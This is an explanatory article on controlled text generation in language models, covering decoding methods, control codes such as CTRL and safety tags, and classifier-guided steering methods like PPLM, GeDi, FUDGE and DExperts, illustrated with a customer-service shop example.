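# Controlling language model output during generation: control codes, classifier guidance and constrained decoding

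## How a language model writes, and where its output can be controlled

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. Chatbots, coding assistants and translation systems write by running such a model repeatedly, adding a little text each time. People who build on a model usually have requirements for its output, such as that a reply sound friendly, contain a certain number, or follow a file format that another program can read. Controlled generation usually refers to methods that impose such requirements while the model is writing, without retraining it for each one. Some of these methods only make the desired output more likely, while stricter ones rule out every output that breaks a rule. Xu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets*, describe the strict kind as a standard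 mechanism that the major model providers now offer.

### Tokens and probabilities

A model reads and writes in tokens. A token is often a word, part of a word or a few characters, and it comes from a fixed vocabulary that the developers choose before they train the model. The seven vocabulary families that Xu and Bouyarmane worked with ranged in size from 32,000 to 262,000 tokens. *The Life of a Token* (2026) repeats the common rule of thumb that one token of English is about four characters or three quarters of a word. The rule is rough, as Roberts, Han and Albanie (2026) show in *How Long Is a Piece of String?*, where "antidisestablishmentarianism" is four tokens in the Fuyu model and nine in the early Llama models. Token boundaries reflect which strings of letters were common in the text used to build the vocabulary, and this complicates control because a file format may need boundaries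 in other places.

At each step the model takes the prompt and the prefix (the part of the output written so far) and returns the next-token distribution, which is a probability for every token in the vocabulary. One of these is the end token, with which the model ends its output. The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities at each step:

P(w₁, …, w_T) = P(w₁) · P(w₂ | w₁) · … · P(w_T | w₁, …, w_T₋₁)

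The model first gives each token v a score z_v, which can be any number. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities: p(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ exp(z_u), where the sum runs over all tokens u. Because an exponential is never zero, every token keeps some probability at every step, even where it would be absurd. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) calculates that if the implausible tokens together hold 3 percent of the probability at each step, a 500-token text drawn from the unaltered distribution has about a one in four million chance of containing none of them. The same work describes high probability as "typical, not correct". The model gives a high probability to a sentence that people often write in similar contexts, which is not evidence that it is true in this one.

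### From probabilities to a text

At each step, the model outputs a probability distribution over all possible next tokens, and a separate procedure, decoding, turns the successive distributions into text. Suppose a shop uses a model to answer customers, and the reply so far is "Your parcel is". For simplicity, assume only four tokens can come next: "late" with probability 0.40, "delayed" with 0.30, "on" (as in "on its way") with 0.20 and "lost" with 0.10.

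Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, here "late". Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so "late" comes up in about 40 of 100 replies and "lost" in about 10. Most systems adjust the distribution before the draw. A setting called temperature, T, raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. At T = 0.5, the probability of "late" rises from 0.40 to 0.53 and that of "lost" falls from 0.10 to 0.03. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so p = 0.9 would drop only "lost" here. Aboulalaâ calls top-p the default in deployed chat systems.

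Greedy decoding considers only the next token, and the most likely first token can lead to an unlikely text. If the best continuation has probability 0.30 after "late", 0.60 after "delayed" and 0.95 after "on", greedy decoding picks "late" and produces a two-token text of probability 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.12. Beam search keeps several partial outputs, extends each by every possible token, and retains the best few. A beam of two keeps "late" and "delayed" after the first step and finds a text of probability 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18. It drops "on", which begins the most likely text, with probability 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.19. A beam of three would have found that text. Beam search therefore usually returns a more likely text than greedy decoding does, but it isn't guaranteed to return the most likely one.

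The most probable text may not be the most desirable. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Stahlberg and Byrne used exact search to find the most probable output of translation systems and often got the empty string. According to Aboulalaâ, developers of chat and creative-writing systems have largely abandoned beam search because its results there tend to be short, bland or repetitive. Beam search works well in translation, where the input largely determines the output, and it is also useful when a text must contain particular words.

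### Three places to intervene

The shop can change what happens after "Your parcel is" in three ways. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Next token | Model's own probability | With a label for friendly text in front | Reweighted by a friendliness score | Only the shop's status words allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| late | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0 |
| delayed | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| on | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0 |
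| lost | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.25 |

One way to control the output is to change the text the model reads before it writes. The shop might add a request to the prompt, or a label that the model learned in training to associate with friendly text. The model then computes a new distribution, but the shop doesn't set the probabilities directly.

It can also reweight the probabilities without changing the input. Here a second model estimates how likely the reply is to be friendly after each candidate: 0.3 for "late", 0.5 for "delayed", 0.9 for "on" and 0.1 for "lost". Multiplying each probability by its estimate and dividing by the sum of these products, 0.46, gives the fourth column. "Lost" is now rare but will still appear in about one reply in 46.

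The last column sets some probabilities to zero. Suppose the shop's software accepts only the status words "delayed", "lost" and "delivered". A token mask, which is a list of the tokens that may come next, removes "late" and "on", so neither can appear at this point. The decoding procedure then divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, 0.40. The probability of "lost" rises from 0.10 to 0.25, because the mask ignores tone and keeps the three-to-one ratio between the two remaining tokens. Top-k and top-p sampling also set probabilities to zero, but for unlikely tokens, which may not be the ones that break a rule.

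Welleck and colleagues put reweighting and exclusion into one formula over whole outputs. They aim to draw an output y with probability proportional to p(y | x) · c(y), where x is the prompt, p is the model's own distribution and c(y) measures how well y meets the requirement. Using a classifier's estimate between 0 and 1 as c reweights the outputs, so those that better meet the requirement become more common, while a c that takes only the values 0 and 1 excludes every output for which c(y) is 0.

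Fine-tuning trains a model further on chosen examples. This changes the weights from which the model computes all its probabilities, and each new requirement needs another round of training. Control during decoding leaves the weights unchanged. So does a request in the prompt, but nothing outside the model enforces that request. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and Graf, 2025) reported that even the strongest models of mid-2025 struggled with instructions as simple as "only answer with yes or no".

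### Soft control and hard constraints

Soft control makes a property more likely but does not guarantee it. The label and the friendliness score are both soft controls. A hard constraint allows only outputs from a specified set.

*Imprompt* (2026) defines a constraint on strings as a true-or-false test that a program can run on any string. The permitted set is all the strings that pass. It may be finite, like a list of product names, or infinite, like all valid documents in JSON, a common text format for passing data between programs. Because the set contains strings of characters, whether a string belongs to it doesn't depend on how a particular model would split that string into tokens.

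Other papers distinguish hard from soft control differently. *A Plug-and-Play Method for Controlled Text Generation* (2021) separates them by what is being controlled, so steering mood or general topic is soft control, and ensuring an explicit condition, such as the presence of given words, is hard control. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *VerIF*, call a requirement hard if simple code can check it. They then train models to follow such requirements more often, which is soft control by the definition above. Gârbacea and Mei (2022), in *Why is constrained neural language generation particularly challenging?*, come closest to that definition's strict sense of hard control, reserving "hard-constrained" for generation that excludes any sentence failing the condition.

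### Two questions that sort a requirement

Anyone choosing a method can first ask whether a program could tell, from the finished text alone, if the text meets the requirement. Without such a test, there is no definite set of permitted outputs to enforce. A program can easily check length, format and keywords, but style needs judgment. Peng and colleagues compared code with a language model as checkers on pairs of replies, one of which followed the instructions better. When the worse reply broke only a rule about length, format or keywords, code identified it nearly twice as often as the language model. When the fault was in style or content, the language model did more than three times as well as the code.

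The other question is whether a program can decide from a prefix, the text written so far, if some continuation would meet the requirement. *ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of writing a sum of odd integers whose total is even. `1+2` fails as a finished answer, but it can still be completed as a prefix because further digits may turn the 2 into 221. The prefix `1+2+` cannot be completed, since the even number 2 is now fixed. In the paper's notation, a prefix ω is completable under a constraint Φ if there is some string ω′ such that Φ(ωω′) holds. A program that can decide this for every prefix can also determine which next tokens to forbid.

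Nagy and colleagues point out that for computer code, no general procedure can decide whether a prefix can be completed into a valid program, even when each finished program can be checked. Testing can also take too much computation. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) observe in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* that a mask needs a test fast enough to cover the whole vocabulary at every step, and running code to see if it works is rarely that fast.

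Now suppose the shop wants each reply as a JSON document with three fields, `message`, `product` and `delivery_date`, and has five requirements for it.

| Requirement | Decidable from the finished text? | Decidable from a prefix? | Kind of method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly tone | No, it takes judgment | No | Control code or attribute classifier |
| Mentions the order number | Yes | Yes, but a prefix almost never fails | Search that makes required words appear |
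| Valid JSON with the three fields | Yes | Yes | Token mask built from a schema |
| Names only products in stock | Yes, given the stock list | Yes, inside the `product` field | Token mask built from the list |
| States the true delivery date | No | No | Check against the shop's records |

Valid JSON is comparatively easy to enforce because a program can check at every step whether the text so far could still become valid. For example, it can rule out a reply that opens with "Dear" but not one that opens with `{"message": "`.

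A test of the prefix has almost nothing to forbid when the requirement is to include the order number, because until the model tries to finish, it could always add the number in the next sentence. Elkoussy and Perez (2026) ran into the same difficulty in *AgentLTL* with rules for AI systems that call software tools. Their system blocks a call that definitely breaks a rule, but it has to wait until the run is over to enforce a rule that some event must eventually happen. For the shop, a mask could prevent the model from ending the message before the number has appeared, but it wouldn't help the model work the number into a sensible sentence. A search over several partial texts therefore suits this requirement better.

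A rule that the model may name only products in stock is easier to enforce in a `product` field than in free prose. In free prose, a program would first have to work out which phrases refer to products, and "the blue one" might be such a phrase. In the `product` field, the permitted strings are the entries on the stock list, so the program can check whether each prefix begins one of them. The constraint depends on the list being accurate when the shop loads it, and it permits any item in stock, including one the customer never ordered.

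For tone, the answer to both questions is no, but a classifier can still estimate from a prefix how friendly the finished message is likely to be, which is enough for soft control. Both answers are also no for the delivery date, but for a different reason. A mask can ensure that `delivery_date` holds a date, but it can't check that the date is right, because `2026-12-09` is the same ten characters whether or not the parcel arrives that day. The expected date is in the shop's order records, so a program with access to them has to check the model's date against the records or fill in the field itself.

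## Setting topic and style with control codes

A control code is a label that developers place before every training text that has a certain property, such as a friendly tone. The model learns what sort of text tends to follow the label, so a user who later puts it before a prompt gets more text of that sort. The label works only if the model saw it during training.

Translation researchers were using such labels by 2016. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2016), in *Controlling Politeness in Neural Machine Translation via Side Constraints*, marked English sentences as polite or informal so that their system would translate "you" into German as the polite *Sie* or the informal *du*. *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes a single model that translates between many languages and uses a token at the start of the input to select the target language.

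### Learning a code from labelled text

Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, brought the method to general text. Their model, CTRL, has 1.63 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and they trained it on 140 GB of text. Nobody had to label that text by hand, because its source supplied the code: `Wikipedia` for encyclopedia articles, `Books` for Project Gutenberg, `Reviews` for Amazon product reviews, `Horror` for posts from the Reddit forum r/nosleep. They cut the text into sequences of 256 or 512 tokens and put the code at the start of each one. The model learned the distribution of texts x given a code c:

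p(x | c) = p(x₁ | c) · p(x₂ | x₁, c) · … · p(x_n | x₁, …, x_n₋₁, c)

This is the usual product of next-token probabilities, except that each one is also conditioned on c, so the code affects even the first token. Any prompt goes after the code. Given `Horror` and the prompt "A knife", CTRL generated "A knife handle pulled through the open hole in the front." Given `Reviews` and the same prompt, it generated "A knife is a tool and this one does the job well."

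A second code can narrow the first. After `Reviews`, a rating of 5.0 produced praise for a hair product, and 1.0 produced a complaint about a flimsy case. For general web pages, the code was the page's address, and users could invent addresses that followed the usual pattern. Keskar and colleagues made up three CNN addresses, identical except for the year, for a story about a US president meeting a British prime minister. CTRL wrote about Bush and Blair for 2007, Obama and Cameron for 2014, and Trump and May for 2018. The 2007 text reads like a CNN report, but its address was dated September, and Blair had left office that June. The code influenced the style and the period, but nothing in the method checked whether the meeting took place.

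### Working back from a text to its code

A model that gives p(text | code) can also estimate which code a given text fits best. Bayes' rule turns the one probability into the other:

p(code | text) ∝ p(text | code) · p(code)

The prior, p(code), is how likely each code is before we see the text. This table uses invented numbers for the sentence "My landlord is suing me for unpaid rent" and assumes there are only three codes.

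| Code | p(text given code) | Result with equal priors | Share of training data | Result with that share as prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 6 × 10⁻¹² | 60% | 5% | 22% |
| Finance | 3 × 10⁻¹² | 30% | 5% | 11% |
| Reviews | 1 × 10⁻¹² | 10% | 90% | 67% |

If the priors match each source's share of the training data, product reviews rank first because there are so many of them. Keskar and colleagues ran into this problem and used equal priors instead. CTRL then ranked Reddit's legal advice forum first for the landlord sentence and its personal finance forum second.

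The CTRL paper calls this source attribution. Small changes to the text can change the result. For "Global warming is a lie.", a forum for unpopular opinions ranked highest, but without the full stop, a forum for simple explanations did. The ranking measures only how well the wording fits each source, not whether the statement is true. GeDi, a later method, also uses Bayes' rule to turn a code-conditioned model into a classifier during decoding.

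### Tags for quality and safety

CTRL's codes record where a text came from, but a code can also record a judgment of the text. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) scored every sentence of their training data with a toxicity classifier and put a "good" or "bad" token before each one based on its score. They trained a small model of 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens and started every generated text with the "good" token. Its output had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model with ordinary training. The same classifier was used for both the labels and the measurements, so neither score would reflect kinds of toxicity that it misses.

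Korbak and colleagues also tried deleting the bad text instead of labelling it. This worked well against toxicity, but in their other two tasks, avoiding personal information and following a style guide for Python code, it reduced the model's general ability more than any other method they tested. A model can still learn from bad text that is labelled rather than deleted.

The timing of the labels also mattered. The group compared their model, which saw the labels throughout training, with models that saw them only in the last part. In the personal-information task, an adversary had to refine its prompts for ten rounds to get as bad a score from the first model as it got from the late-labelled one after a single round. Even so, the scores kept getting worse with every round and showed no sign of levelling off.

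In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scattered a tag for harmful text through text that their classifiers rated unsafe, at 5 percent of the positions, and never put it in safe text. During decoding, the probability that the model gives to the tag as the next token serves as a warning. Their version of beam search discards the half of the candidates with the highest tag probability, then keeps the most likely of the rest.

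They tested models of 1.7 billion parameters on harmful requests after further training on mathematics problems, which tends to weaken safety training. A model trained on ordinary web data complied with 38.8 percent of the requests. Rewriting unsafe texts and adding examples of refusals and moral explanations lowered this to 20.0 percent, and adding the tag lowered it to 8.4 percent. A model that saw the tag only during fine-tuning complied with about 30 percent, but it had standard pretraining, so some of the gap may come from the other changes to the data. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) also supports introducing interventions early for ordinary decoding, either at the start of pretraining or a fifth of the way through.

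### Graded codes

A "positive" label does not distinguish a lukewarm review from a rave. In *LiFi*, Shi, Cai and Yang (2024) replaced the single label with a classifier's scores for each attribute, so an article about an athlete's business plans can count partly as sports and partly as business. For their sentiment test, they trained the classifier on about 8,500 labelled film reviews and used it to score another 50,000 unlabelled ones.

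They left the base model, GPT-2 Medium, unchanged and trained small add-on networks called adapters, one set for each attribute. The code decides how strongly each set acts. If c_k is the score for attribute k, its adapters get the weight

w_k = exp(c_k / T) / Σ exp(c_i / T)

where training sets T separately for each position in the network. To generate, the user gives the wanted attribute a positive score α and all the others zero. With two attributes and T = 1, α = 2 gives the wanted adapters a weight of 0.88, and α = 4 gives them 0.98. A higher α made the attribute more frequent and the text somewhat less fluent. The adapters added about 4 percent to the model's size, and generation took 1.4 times as long.

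When Shi and colleagues asked for positive texts from neutral prompts, a separate classifier judged 99 percent of the results positive, and when they asked for negative texts, it judged 98 percent negative.

### Codes in current models

People who use today's chat models mostly set topic and tone with ordinary instructions. Labels that a model learned in training are now used mainly to control how it operates. Google's *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting* lists the model's reserved control tokens, including those that mark which parts of a conversation are system instructions and which come from the user. Another token, placed at the start of the system instruction, makes the model reason before it answers, according to *Gemma 4*, a guide from Unsloth, which makes software for running and fine-tuning models.

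The gpt-oss models that OpenAI released in 2025 have a reasoning effort setting in the system message. According to TechRepublic's *Simple Prompting Hack for OpenAI’s New Open-Weight Models*, the line "Reasoning: high" makes the models reason at length, "Reasoning: low" gives faster replies, and medium is the default. These settings are control codes in the same sense as CTRL's, but they change the amount of reasoning, while the prompt determines topic and style.

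### Choosing the labels

The work needed to produce labels is a large part of deciding which ones to train a model with. Web addresses need no extra work because they come with the text. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the site's address before each document and matched a normally trained model with 33 percent less data. Short topic labels written by a language model for each document worked about as well, but generating them took roughly 1,500 hours of GPU time, about as much as training the model itself.

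Very broad labels help less. Gao and colleagues got a smaller benefit when they kept only the ending of the address, such as "org". *Beyond URLs* (2025) reports that with full addresses or finely graded quality scores, a model needed 60 billion tokens to reach the level that otherwise took 100 billion, and that using both together added nothing. These experiments measured how fast a model learned, not how well labels steer it. Gao and colleagues got the same gain in learning even when they replaced each address with a random string. Readable labels are better for control, however, because a user could hardly invent a new random string and expect it to mean something to the model.

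The labels also have to be accurate. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports a check of a classifier released by Maini and colleagues. Of 975 documents that the classifier rated as severely harmful, only 2.7 percent were, and 61 percent were harmless. Typical false alarms included source code and safety data sheets. Maini and colleagues had combined two classifiers and taken the higher score to miss as little harmful text as possible, which makes false alarms more common. A model that accurately learns a "harmful" tag based on such ratings will also associate it with safety data sheets, and a decoder that avoids the tag may then avoid useful safety information.

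Some of the training text should stay unlabelled so that the model doesn't come to depend on labels. When Gao and colleagues put an address before every training document and then used the model without one, its average score over ten tests was 50.3, against 55.7 for ordinary training. They solved this by leaving out the addresses for the last tenth of training. Sennrich and colleagues had marked only half of their sentences for the same reason. The problem may not disappear entirely. In experiments with artificial languages, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that models trained with labels were worse at inferring the kind of text from a short prompt, although they caught up on longer ones.

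### How control codes fail

A control code gives only soft control, because no token's probability falls to zero under it. Better training would not eliminate unwanted output. If 2 percent of the training texts labelled "friendly" are rude, a model that has learned its data perfectly will be rude in 2 percent of its replies under that code.

A control code can also reproduce other properties of the text it was attached to in training. Shi and colleagues used film reviews as examples for controlling sentiment. When asked to continue "The worst of it all" positively, their model wrote that it "is an imaginative and sometimes beautiful romantic comedy". The output counts as positive, so a sentiment score won't reveal the unwanted shift to film reviews. These extra properties can be useful. Gao and colleagues found that Wikipedia's web address made their model's output less toxic. The choice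 of address also affected accuracy. Their model answered 60.9 percent of a set of common-sense questions correctly with a trivia site's address in front, and 53.6 percent with that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts.

For the shop, this could lead to false replies, which are worse than an odd tone. In the earlier example, the friendly label made "on its way" more likely. If the friendly messages in the training data were mostly about parcels that were arriving, the label makes good news more likely wherever the parcel is. The shop can check for this by running the same prompts with and without the label and comparing the replies' claims as well as their tone.

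A strong prompt can override the code. Sennrich and colleagues got polite or neutral German in 96 percent of sentences when they asked for polite output, but "You foolish boy" came out in the informal form whichever label they used. They call their labels "only soft constraints". Imperfect labels explain some of this. Suppose 95 percent of the sentences labelled polite really are polite (odds of 19 to 1), and a phrase in the prompt is 100 times as common in informal sentences as in polite ones. If the labelling errors are unrelated to the phrase, the odds become 19 to 100, and a perfectly trained model given the polite label and that phrase will produce polite text only 16 percent of the time. LiFi was less affected by the prompt than the methods it was compared with, but its success rate still fell to 88 percent when it had to follow a negative prompt with positive text, and to 86 percent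 when it had to follow a positive prompt with negative text.

Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, tried to make codes harder to override by keeping them apart from the text. Without a code, a model has to guess the kind of text f from the prefix:

p(next token | prefix) = Σ_f p(next token | prefix, f) · p(f | prefix)

A language model guesses the intended topic and style from the preceding text, so a few sentences in the style of Reddit make more of the same likely. Control codes specify the topic and style directly, so the model doesn't have to guess them. In one 3-billion-parameter model, a separate network reads the codes and passes them to the network that generates the text, and the text cannot change them. Its training data also included pieces of different documents spliced together, which made the preceding text less useful for predicting what came next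 and the codes more useful.

They then had a language model write additions to the prompt meant to remove the chosen topic from the reply. The separate codes kept 92 percent of their effect. A comparable model that read the same codes in its prompt kept 73 percent, and plain instructions to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a stronger model, kept 26 percent. An attacker who could alter the model's internal values still removed most of the effect. Labelling enough text to train without repetition also takes a lot of computing, by their estimate about half as much as the training itself.

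Finally, there may be no code for what the user wants. *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019) compared another method with CTRL on seven topics, but CTRL had no matching code for two of them, the military and space. Adding a code requires more training on newly labelled text. Castillo and colleagues reduced this problem with a vocabulary of 844 codes, which they derived from features inside another language model. A program translates a one-sentence description into a mixture of these codes. On concepts that the program had not seen, its mixtures had a similarity of 0.41 to ones calculated from examples, where 1 would be a perfect match. The mixtures cover many requests nobody planned for, but a property that none of them describes would still need new training.

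## Steering toward an attribute with a classifier

An attribute classifier can steer a language model toward a property that has no control code. The classifier is a separate model, usually much smaller, that developers can attach to an existing language model. The shop could train one on a few thousand old messages that its staff have marked friendly or unfriendly, and use its estimates to reweight the possible next tokens, as in the parcel example. To control formality instead, the shop would replace the classifier and leave the language model unchanged.

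### The reweighting formula

Let a stand for the wanted attribute and v for a candidate token. The language model supplies p(v | prefix), but the decoding procedure needs p(v | prefix, a), the probability of v in those texts that end up with the attribute. Bayes' rule connects them:

p(v | prefix, a) = p(v | prefix) · p(a | prefix, v) / p(a | prefix)

The denominator is the same for every candidate, so it only rescales the result:

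p(v | prefix, a) ∝ p(v | prefix) · p(a | prefix, v)

The classifier estimates p(a | prefix, v). Yang and Klein (2021) emphasize in *FUDGE* that the classifier must predict from an unfinished text whether the finished text will have the attribute.

Suppose a customer has asked for a refund, the reply so far is "We", and only three tokens can follow. The numbers are invented.

| Next token | Model's own probability | Classifier's estimate | Reweighted | Reweighted with the estimate squared |
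|---|---|---|---|---|
| cannot | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| can | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| gladly | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.67 |

The products for the fourth column are 0.05, 0.15 and 0.18, which sum to 0.38. If the classifier is right, 0.38 is also the chance that an unsteered reply beginning with "We" would be friendly. Squaring the classifier's estimates before multiplying makes the steering stronger. In general, a weight w replaces each estimate with p(a | prefix, v)^w. A weight of 0 leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged, a weight of 1 follows Bayes' rule, and a higher weight favors the attribute more strongly than Bayes' rule does.

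Like the friendly label, steering with a classifier can change what a reply promises. It has made replies more likely to promise a refund, whether or not the customer is entitled to one.

Over a whole text, the exact formula has a useful property. Each step multiplies the model's own probability by p(a | prefix, v) / p(a | prefix), and the numerator at one step is the denominator at the next. Everything cancels except the last numerator and the first denominator:

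P(text | a) = P(text) · p(a | text) / p(a | prompt)

With perfect estimates and a weight of 1, the procedure therefore samples from the model's distribution over texts that have the attribute. The same is true when the attribute is that the finished text will be valid, as with the format constraints discussed later. Real classifiers give estimates that are inconsistent from one prefix to the next, so the terms no longer cancel.

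Applying the formula directly also takes a lot of computation, because an ordinary classifier would have to run on the prefix with each candidate token attached, tens of thousands of times per output token. PPLM, GeDi and FUDGE, the best-known methods of this kind, differ mainly in how they avoid this.

### PPLM: adjusting the model's internal state

*Plug and Play Language Models* introduces PPLM, which changes the activations from which the language model computes its next-token distribution, rather than scoring the candidate tokens one by one.

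A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, stores sets of numbers called keys and values for every token it has read. The earlier text influences later predictions only through these numbers. Before each new token, PPLM does the following:

1. It runs the language model, and an attribute model estimates how likely the text is to have the attribute.
2. It calculates the gradient, which shows how a small change to each stored number would affect that estimate, and moves the numbers in the direction that raises it. It usually takes 3 to 10 such steps.
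3. It runs the language model again with the altered numbers and draws a token from the new distribution.

The attribute model can be very simple. For topics, it was a list of words, and the score was the logarithm of their total probability as the next token. For sentiment, it was a single-layer classifier with about a thousand parameters per attribute that took the language model's internal representations as input. Even the word lists affected words that weren't on them. In one text steered toward science, "question" and "philosophers" appeared before "laws", which was the first word in the text from the list.

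Gradient steps alone soon produce what the paper calls "unrealistic adversarial or fooling examples", texts that score well with the attribute model but don't read like real language. To guard against this, PPLM adds a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the altered next-token distribution has moved from the original. It also mixes the two distributions. If p is the original probability of a token and p̃ the altered one, PPLM samples in proportion to p̃^γ · p^(1−γ), with γ between 0.8 and 0.95. This makes it less likely to sample tokens that were originally very improbable. Finally, PPLM can generate several texts, discard the repetitive ones and keep the one that the attribute model scores highest.

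The experiments used a 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a family of models that OpenAI released in 2019. The table gives the percentage of texts that human judges said had the wanted topic or sentiment.

| Method | Topic | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 11.1 | 19.3 |
| Picking the best of several texts | 15.8 | 41.5 |
| Gradient steps | 46.9 | 39.6 |
| Both | 51.7 | 73.7 |

Picking the best of several finished texts worked about as well as gradient steps for sentiment but did little for topic. This method can only find texts that the model already produces. If 30 percent of a model's texts have the desired attribute, a batch of ten has a 97 percent chance of containing at least one, but if only 2 percent have it, the chance is 18 percent. Picking is still worth trying first because it needs no access to the model's internals.

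### GeDi: comparing two control codes

The CTRL model could work back from a text to the control code that fitted it best. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, put the same calculation to use at every step of decoding. They trained a language model of 345 million parameters with two opposed codes, such as positive and negative, and used it to guide GPT2-XL, which has 1.5 billion. With c for the wanted code, c̄ for its opposite and equal priors, the classifier's estimate is

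p(c | text) = P(text | c) / (P(text | c) + P(text | c̄))

A language model gives the probabilities of all possible next tokens in a single run, so two runs of the small model, one under each code, give the estimate for every candidate.

Comparing the codes also cancels much of what their training texts have in common. Suppose the small model learned from film reviews, and the prefix so far is equally likely under both codes. If "cinematic" has a probability of 0.010 under each code, the estimated probability that the text is positive with that word added is 0.5, so the guidance neither favours nor penalizes it. If "wonderful" has a probability of 0.008 under the positive code and 0.002 under the negative one, the estimate is 0.8. Krause and colleagues tested this with the opening lines of book chapters. Human raters said that 61 percent of the continuations resembled film reviews when the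 small model generated them itself under the positive code, compared with 2 percent when it only guided GPT2-XL.

In the full method, Krause and colleagues modify the plain formula. They divide the log-probability of the text by its length, which keeps the estimates for different candidates close together, and then apply a weight of 30. If two candidates have estimates of 0.70 and 0.72, that weight multiplies the odds of the better one over the other by 2.3. They also remove all tokens except those with an estimate above 0.8 and as many of the best-rated tokens as it takes to hold 20 percent of the reweighted probability.

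Human raters gave GPT2-XL's text an average toxicity score of 1.45 without guidance and 1.17 with it, on a scale from 1 to 3. They rated the language of the guided text slightly higher, at 3.44 out of 4 against 3.23 for the unguided text.

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, also use a pair of opposed models, an "expert" trained on wanted text and an "anti-expert" trained on unwanted text. They add the difference between the two models' scores to the main model's score for each token. In terms of probabilities, this gives

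p(v | prefix) · (p⁺(v | prefix) / p⁻(v | prefix))^α

before rescaling, where p⁺ comes from the expert and p⁻ from the anti-expert. If a token is four times as likely under the expert and α is 2, its probability goes up by a factor of 16. The ratio p⁺/p⁻ is the factor by which the new token changes the odds of the wanted attribute in GeDi's calculation, so the methods are closely related, but GeDi also counts the evidence from the text so far. DExperts considers only tokens that the main model already finds plausible, which prevents the experts from bringing in absurd ones.

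### FUDGE: training on unfinished texts

Yang and Klein train an ordinary classifier on prefixes of labeled texts. They turn a formal text of 80 tokens into 80 examples, starting with the first token, then the first two tokens, and so on, and label each one "formal". Because many texts begin the same way and end differently, the classifier learns how often a given beginning leads to a formal text. This is the quantity in the formula, as long as the training texts resemble what the language model would write. For their poetry and topic experiments, they train on ten million texts sampled from GPT-2. To save time, they use a small network and score only the language model's 200 most likely next tokens.

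The poetry test shows why predicting the finished text helps. Each system had to complete a Shakespeare couplet with a ten-syllable line that kept the metre, rhymed and ended a sentence. After a line ending in "fear", FUDGE wrote "for this shall be the end. That's pretty clear." Without "pretty", the rhyme would have come on the eighth syllable instead of the tenth. FUDGE met all the conditions in 44 percent of cases, compared with 21 percent for fine-tuned GPT-2 and none for PPLM.

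The poetry program used separate classifiers for metre, rhyme and the end of the sentence, and added the logarithms of their estimates. This is correct if the properties are independent given the prefix, but often they aren't. For example, a shop that wanted friendly refusals would be combining two properties that rarely occur together in its old messages.

In a test of topic control, human judges found 74 percent of FUDGE's texts on topic, compared with 45 percent of PPLM's, and rated FUDGE's as slightly more fluent. PPLM's texts in this comparison were single samples, not the best of several.

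### Cost and access

| Method | What it needs from the main model | What developers have to train | Data in the original experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | Internal state and gradients | Nothing for a word list, otherwise a one-layer classifier | Labelled sentences from film reviews |
| GeDi | Next-token probabilities | A small language model with two opposed codes | Film reviews, online comments, news articles |
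| FUDGE | Probabilities of the top 200 tokens | A small classifier for prefixes | Ten million GPT-2 texts, or sentences labelled for formality |
| DExperts | Next-token probabilities, of which the top 100 were enough | Usually two small language models | 160,000 toxic and 1.4 million non-toxic comments |

PPLM is much slower than GeDi or FUDGE. Krause and colleagues measured 0.060 seconds per token for GPT2-XL alone, 0.095 with GeDi and 3.116 with PPLM at ten gradient steps, so a 200-token reply takes 12 seconds without steering, 19 with GeDi and more than ten minutes with PPLM. Yang and Klein needed 15 minutes to generate 420 short texts with FUDGE and a few hours with PPLM.

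Liu and colleagues reduced toxicity about as much as GeDi did after training their models on only 40,960 tokens each of toxic and nontoxic text. The toxic portion was about 650 comments, and training took three minutes on one graphics processor. They also steered a version of GPT-3 that they could reach only through OpenAI's interface, which at that time returned the probabilities of the 100 most likely tokens. Steering reduced the share of prompts that led to at least one toxic text in 25 attempts from 51.5 percent to 11.1 percent.

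GeDi, FUDGE and DExperts combine probabilities token by token, so the guiding model has to use the same vocabulary as the main model. If a provider returns only finished text, none of the methods in the table will work, but the shop can still request several replies and use a classifier to pick the best.

### Newer tests

The results above come mostly from GPT-2, and later tests have sometimes given different results. In *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, Lorandi and Belz (2026) ran 12 published systems on the same prompts and scored the output with the same three classifiers for each attribute. They included a prompted chat model, the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMa2, but kept the steering methods on GPT-2. The table shows the percentage of texts classified as having the wanted attribute, averaged over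 the three classifiers.

| System | Sentiment | Topic |
|---|---|---|
| GeDi | 91.2 | 84.0 |
| LLaMa2 with a plain request | 90.7 | 55.6 |
| PPLM | 73.8 | 72.1 |
| DExperts | 50.4 | not tested |

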